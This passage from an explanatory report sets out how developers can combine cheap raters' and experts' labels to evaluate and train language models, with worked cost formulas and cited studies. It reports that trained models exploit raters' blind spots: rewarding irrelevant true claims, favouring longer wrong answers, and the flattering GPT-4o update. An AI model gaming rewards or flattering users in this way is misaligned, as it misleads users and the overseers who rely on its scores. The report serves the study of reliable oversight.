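The overall ranking of the models changed little (a rank correlation of 0.817), so a developer who looked only at the leaderboard could have missed the fault. Physicians also found mistakes in the original criteria, so expert criteria need the same checks as any other answer key. One list deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication.

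### Training that stops early enough

Lee and colleagues picked four high-scoring versions of their model instead of simply choosing the one with the highest reward. They had another model compare each version's answers with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. This check is light, but it does not depend on the reward model.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues trained models on crowd workers' choices. The models' win rate rose with the reward up to a point, then fell as the reward kept rising. Simulated raters reproduced this fall only after the researchers mixed different simulated ones and randomly reversed a quarter of their verdicts. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the training feedback and judged the results, the win rate showed no such fall, so a developer relying on that set-up would have trained for too long.

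Training against a fact-checker has similar problems. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more accurate. They applied each to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of longer writing tasks. The methods produced almost no significant improvement over the original model. Two lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by about 25 and 18 points.

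The rewards missed some flaws in the answers. One method's reward counts a claim as correct if evidence supports it, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained irrelevant claims. Another method taught its model to give one-word answers, even to requests for long ones. The evaluation also counted supported but irrelevant claims as correct, and removing them lowered the measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

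These results do not prove that the original methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues had to rebuild parts of them and used only a tenth of the published training for one method. There is stronger evidence that the rewards left out relevance, which means a model can earn high rewards for claims that are true but irrelevant.

### When the aim is to please

If there is no fact to get wrong, ordinary raters can set the standard themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced human raters with a model, one at a time, and measured how much the group's agreement changed. The model was statistically indistinguishable from a person when rating films, but the test could not establish this for ratings of whether political statements were true. This fits with matching people's taste being easier than matching their factual judgments, though it does not prove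 that the model was worse at judging the statements.

Publishers who want to sell to general readers can likewise rely on those readers' liking for fine-tuned fiction, but they should still recruit raters who resemble their customers. AlpacaFarm screened its 16 crowd workers for agreement with the researchers, so the workers' preferences may not represent the public's.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did not meet this condition. Users' thumbs-up ratings measured whether they liked an answer, but OpenAI also wanted the model to be honest with them.

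### Disagreement about ambiguous texts

Cheap raters sometimes disagree with experts because the question itself is unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reran text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, classified 100 texts per study using the same written rules, answering questions such as whether a passage contained negative campaigning. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each classified 20 texts from one study.

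In the seven studies where the three people agreed best, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and their agreement with all but the oldest model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, agreement was much lower among the people (0.28) and between them and those models (0.29 to 0.44). In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

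The researchers also compared each model with one person at a time to see which texts caused the disagreement. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched that person 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when they did not. The crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the researchers.

Clearer rules helped in a task about how often leaders discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers added better definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

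Ambiguity does not explain all the disagreement. In the seven studies with better agreement, the people were split on only about a fifth of the texts. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about half of the disagreement between models fell on texts that all three people had classified the same way. Clearer rules may not settle those cases, and some may be mistakes by a model. Nakamura and colleagues had no answer key, so they cannot say how often all three people were wrong. But if cheap raters disagree with experts only on texts that also divide the experts, a developer can reasonably start by improving the instructions.

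### Checking a gain with a second expert sample

A small expert sample can show whether a rise in approval is real. Suppose an expert marks 200 random outputs from the old model and 200 from the new one, without knowing which model wrote which. The developer also collects the cheap raters' verdicts on the same outputs. The table uses the invented rates from above and shows two possible results for the new model:

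| Model | Right, by expert review | Wrong, by expert review | Right outputs that raters accepted | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 60% |
| After training, real gain | 130 | 70 | 117 | 21 | 69% |
| After training, apparent gain | 100 | 100 | 90 | 48 | 69% |

The cheap raters' approval is identical in the last two rows, and only the expert can tell them apart. A sample from before training is not enough. It would show that raters accept 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and a developer could use those rates to estimate the share of right outputs from the approval rate:

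c = (A − f) / (t − f) = (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 65%.

This is correct for the real gain but 15 points too high for the apparent one, because training raised the false positive rate. Detecting that increase would require a new sample of the trained model's outputs.

Expert agreement can also vary with the model being graded. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had two groups of physicians mark the same answers from 11 models. The groups agreed poorly on about 6% of cases for three of the models, but on 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agreement rate measured on one model's answers may therefore not apply to another's.

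With 200 outputs from each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so a 15-point improvement would be detectable. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take almost 800 from each, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts. The developer should choose the sample at random. Reviewing only the outputs on which cheap raters disagree helps find unclear instructions, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, but it misses every error the raters share.

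Experts also need enough time and help for their judgments to be a good standard. Huang and colleagues' specialists first judged the hidden claims on their own, then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly strong AI checkers. After three rounds of review, they had improved from 60.8% to 90.9%. This help carries some risk, because when a specialist was right and the AI was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer about one time in six.

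Later checks can take much less expert time than the first. The specialists' initial review took 65.5% of their total time, and the final round, which covered only the remaining disputes, took 5.7%. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the test whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. A developer could set a similar trigger for a model in training, such as a fixed rise in the reward, and have experts review a new sample each time the model reaches it.

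## How much is a cheap label worth beside an expert one?

A random sample of expert reviews can show whether an apparent gain is real, but a small sample gives only a rough score. Adding cheap labels can make that score more precise, even when the cheap raters are biased, and a statistical formula converts those labels into an equivalent number of expert labels. No such formula exists for labels used in training, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

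### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs an expert would accept. The expert marks 100 random outputs and accepts 50. Cheap raters mark the same 100 and accept 60, then mark 1,000 others and accept 630. On the shared outputs the cheap raters were 10 points too generous, so the developer subtracts 10 points from their 63% and gets an estimate of 53%.

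Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction into a general method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. The estimate of an average is

C_N − (C_n − E_n),

where C_N is the average cheap label on the N outputs that only the cheap raters marked, C_n is their average on the n shared outputs, and E_n is the expert's average on those same n. The term in brackets measures the cheap raters' bias. Subtracting it makes the estimate right on average, however biased the cheap raters are, as long as the expert's outputs are a random sample of the same kind of output.

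The full correction can do harm when the cheap labels are mostly noise, because the estimate then takes on their noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the expert's average and moves it only part of the way:

E_n + λ(C_N − C_n).

In the example, the cheap raters accepted 63% of the extra outputs and 60% of the shared ones, so the expert may have drawn a slightly hard sample. The weight λ depends on how well the cheap labels track the expert's. If the expert accepted 45 of the 60 shared outputs that the cheap raters accepted, the best λ is 0.57 and the estimate is 51.7%.

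In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) repeatedly sampled human-scored machine translations from WMT and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Without the correction, intervals from GEMBA, a metric in which a language model scores translations, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

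The method needs more than a handful of human labels. In simulations with 20 labels, the standard corrected test found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test that repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random, instead of assuming a bell curve, kept the rate at about 5%.

### A price for each label

The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change from one random sample to the next. Adding cheap labels with the best λ multiplies the variance of the expert-only estimate by

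1 − r² × N / (N + n),

where r is the correlation between cheap and expert labels on the same outputs. It is 0 if the cheap labels carry no information about the expert's verdicts and 1 if they predict them perfectly. For accept-or-reject verdicts, r equals kappa when both raters accept the same share of outputs.

Doubling the number of expert labels halves the variance, so dividing n by this factor gives the number of expert labels that would be equally precise. Suppose a developer has 100 expert labels at $30 each and buys cheap labels for 1,000 other outputs at $0.30 each. The cheap labels cost $300, as much as 10 more expert labels.

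| r | Variance that remains | Equivalent expert labels | Extra expert labels | Value of one cheap label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 109 | 9 | $0.27 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 149 | 49 | $1.46 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 379 | 279 | $8.38 |

At r = 0.3, the developer would have done slightly better to buy the 10 expert labels. The cheap raters must also mark the 100 shared outputs, which costs another $30, so the cheap labels are worth buying only if r is above about 0.33.

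Buying far more cheap labels helps little. At r = 0.6, 10,000 of them would be worth 55 expert labels instead of 49, and the extra $2,700 they cost would have bought 90 expert labels. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 56, because the small expert sample limits how precisely the developer knows the cheap raters' bias. The formula also implies that if an expert label costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the best mix is about 3 cheap labels per expert label at r = 0.3, 7 or 8 at r = 0.6 and 21 at r = 0.9.

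Extra votes on each output can raise r by cancelling random errors, but only up to a point, because a majority vote keeps the errors that most raters share.

A developer can also work out how many labels it needs from the precision it wants. If an expert would accept about half of the outputs, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 384 expert labels. With r = 0.6 and ten extra cheap labels for each expert one, about 260 expert labels are enough, and the total bill falls by a quarter. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to plan such studies when the cheap ratings come from a language model. It accepts model ratings on their own only where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, and keeps experts as the standard for work such as safety assessment and mental health.

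### What experts charge

Expert pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the rates that platforms advertise for AI training. On 4 December 2026, for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertised $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered about four times as much as the worst-paying one. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

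These are advertised rates, which may differ from what people earn, and the developer presumably also pays the platform a margin. At $300 an hour, $30 buys six minutes of an expert's time. A 15-minute verdict costs $75, and cheap labels at $0.30 are then worth buying if r is above about 0.22.

Ordinary raters are not always very cheap. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with a good degree and two or three years' experience, or to postgraduate students. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a model's. If expert labels cost $30 and the developer buys the same numbers of labels as above, $1 labels are worth buying only when r is above 0.54, while one-cent labels are worth buying at almost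 any r.

That makes a mediocre model judge a good purchase for measurement. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time, which is a correlation of about 0.37 if each side of the comparison wins equally often. A thousand of its judgments would then be worth about 14 of the human labels and cost less than one $30 label.

### Why r is lower than it looks

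Developers usually want to know which of two models is better, and by how much. The r that matters then is the correlation between how far apart the expert scores the two models on each prompt and how far apart the cheap rater does. Gao, Sicilia and Shi measured this on their six sets of translations, with 25 to 35 automatic metrics as the cheap raters. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation between the differences was only 0.17 to 0.25, while for the scores of single translations it was 0.27 to 0.43.

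The best metric for English to German would have saved only about 15% of the human labels, even though its average scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the human averages. As with AlpacaFarm's simulated raters, averaging over many outputs hides how poorly the metric judges any single output.

It is still better to compare two models on the same prompts, even though r is lower when they share prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi estimated that using different prompts for each model would raise the variance of the human-only comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

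A cheap rater's scores may also correlate well with experts' scores on one model's outputs and poorly on another's, so the developer has to measure r on the models it is comparing. An r taken from a previous generation of models, or from a published benchmark, can be far off for the current ones. The developer can estimate r from the outputs that both groups rated, though with 100 of them an r of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.18. A wrong estimate mainly wastes money, because the expert sample still removes the bias.

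The basic formula also assumes that the developer picks the comparisons at random. A voting site breaks that assumption if it uses earlier votes to decide which models to pair next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to this case.

### Judges that are no better than the model

Many judges of new models cannot reach the r = 0.9 in the price table. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. An r² of one half saves at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. In the price example, the 1,000 cheap labels would be worth at most 83 expert ones.

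Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge misgrades 10 of the 100. The most useful judge with that error rate catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Only half of its rejections are then correct, and r² is 0.44. If some of the judge's 10 errors are wrong answers it accepts, r² is lower.

High agreement does not show that a judge is reliable, because chance alone produces a lot of agreement when most answers are right. Without an expert sample, even a fairly accurate judge can distort a ranking. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's own answers, 84% of them correct, as the key for a multiple-choice exam. They graded Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it in which they had replaced some wrong answers with right ones. Whenever an improved version correctly answered a question that GPT-4 had got wrong, it was marked wrong, so the ranking was badly distorted.

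In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the judges almost never beat the limit and often did much worse. The exception was strong judges grading Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Earlier studies they reviewed had rarely found gains worth more than 50% extra labels.

The limit applies to crowd workers as well as model judges, but there are ways around it. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reference answer or a physician's checklist. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at best quadruple the value of the expert labels instead of doubling it. Dorner and colleagues also assume that the developer randomly picks which outputs the expert labels. When they sorted the outputs into groups first, the value of the expert labels rarely more than doubled for the strongest models.

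### When the cheap labels train the model

A developer who measures a finished model can subtract the cheap raters' bias. Training changes the outputs that the raters see, which tends to lower r.

In the invented example used earlier for checking a gain, raters accepted 30% of the wrong outputs before training, and r was 0.61. After the apparent gain, they accepted 48%, r fell to 0.45, and 1,000 cheap labels were worth 23 expert labels instead of 52. After the real gain, r was 0.62.

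This can happen without the model becoming deceptive. Suppose raters notice arithmetic mistakes but not false citations. Training on their verdicts removes the arithmetic mistakes, which is a real improvement, but leaves the false citations. Raters then accept most of the outputs that are still wrong, so their verdicts become less and less useful for finding the outputs that need fixing.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* offers some indirect evidence. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 human comparisons for Nvidia, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a copy that contains a planted error. The reward model trained on the English data preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. If the two answers are equally likely to be the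 correct one, this corresponds to a fall in r from 0.69 to 0.20, or from 77 extra expert labels to about 4. Training a language model against this reward model would create an incentive for long answers, and pairs in which the wrong answer is longer would become more common.

The weakness depends on the labels. A reward model trained on comparisons in other languages, from a different labelling company, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. But when Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train the same Llama model, the English one produced the larger gain, even though length swayed it more easily. It raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 62% to 87%, while the multilingual one raised it to 70%. A language model judges that test, and such judges often favour long answers, so part of the larger gain may not reflect better answers.

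### Are specialists' labels worth more in training?

*HelpSteer3* also allows a rough comparison of specialists with general raters. Its science raters needed a relevant degree, and its code raters needed software engineering experience. The next table shows how often reward models trained on each part of the data picked the better answer on RM-Bench and the correct one of two answers on JudgeBench.

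| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All three plus other languages | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The science specialists' labels did about as well as nearly four times as many general ones. This doesn't show that a specialist's label is worth four general labels, because the two groups judged different prompts, and 4,918 general labels might have done just as well as 18,638. A fair test would have both groups label the same pairs, then train on samples of different sizes.

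The reward model trained on the software engineers' labels was the weakest on RM-Bench and did poorly on JudgeBench's coding questions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. An expert label improves a model on what the expert judged, which may not be what the developer later measures.

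Adding the multilingual data to the rest lowered both scores, so mixing labels from groups with different habits can be worse than using fewer labels. This problem doesn't show up in the published agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89). That figure is higher because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the pairs with large disagreements.

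### Sending the hard cases to experts

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose which outputs the experts see. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out the best rule for deciding whether to pay for an expert rating of each output. The benefit of using this rule depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expert's ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread.

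Suppose a cheap rater wrongly accepts 1% of easy outputs and 20% of hard ones, makes no other mistakes, and half of the outputs are easy. If the expert labels a random sample, about half of the labels go to easy outputs, where there is almost nothing to correct. Sending four fifths of the expert labels to the hard half instead gives the same precision as a random sample with about 36% more labels, provided the developer corrects each half separately before averaging. If the rater wrongly accepts 10% of both halves, favoring either half gains nothing.

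The developer needs to know where the cheap raters go wrong. Disagreement between them doesn't reveal the errors they share, so every output should have some chance of going to an expert. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate which kind of label helps most for each item, then divides the budget between true labels and human judgments of AI outputs.

Training pipelines use cruder versions of the same idea. According to Lambert, some send difficult items to people and the rest to a model, though researchers have not yet established where a model's feedback is better than a person's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline for training reward models that starts with a small "gold" set of human comparisons. Model judges then label more pairs, guided by similar pairs from the gold set, often at a tenth or a hundredth of the human price. In the last stage,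 mostly automatic labelling expands the data from hundreds of thousands of pairs to tens of millions. The paper advises budgeting for the gold set first, because it matters most for quality. A blind spot in that set can therefore spread to millions of pairs.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a limited budget for human labels on selected comparisons, has a model label the others, and trains on both. The method is meant to represent users with different preferences fairly. The paper also describes HyPER, an earlier method that predicts the quality of the reward model each mixture of human and model labels would produce and uses those predictions to pick a mixture. HyPER's experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, but not full reinforcement learning, where the language model has the most opportunity to find answers whose flaws the cheap raters miss.
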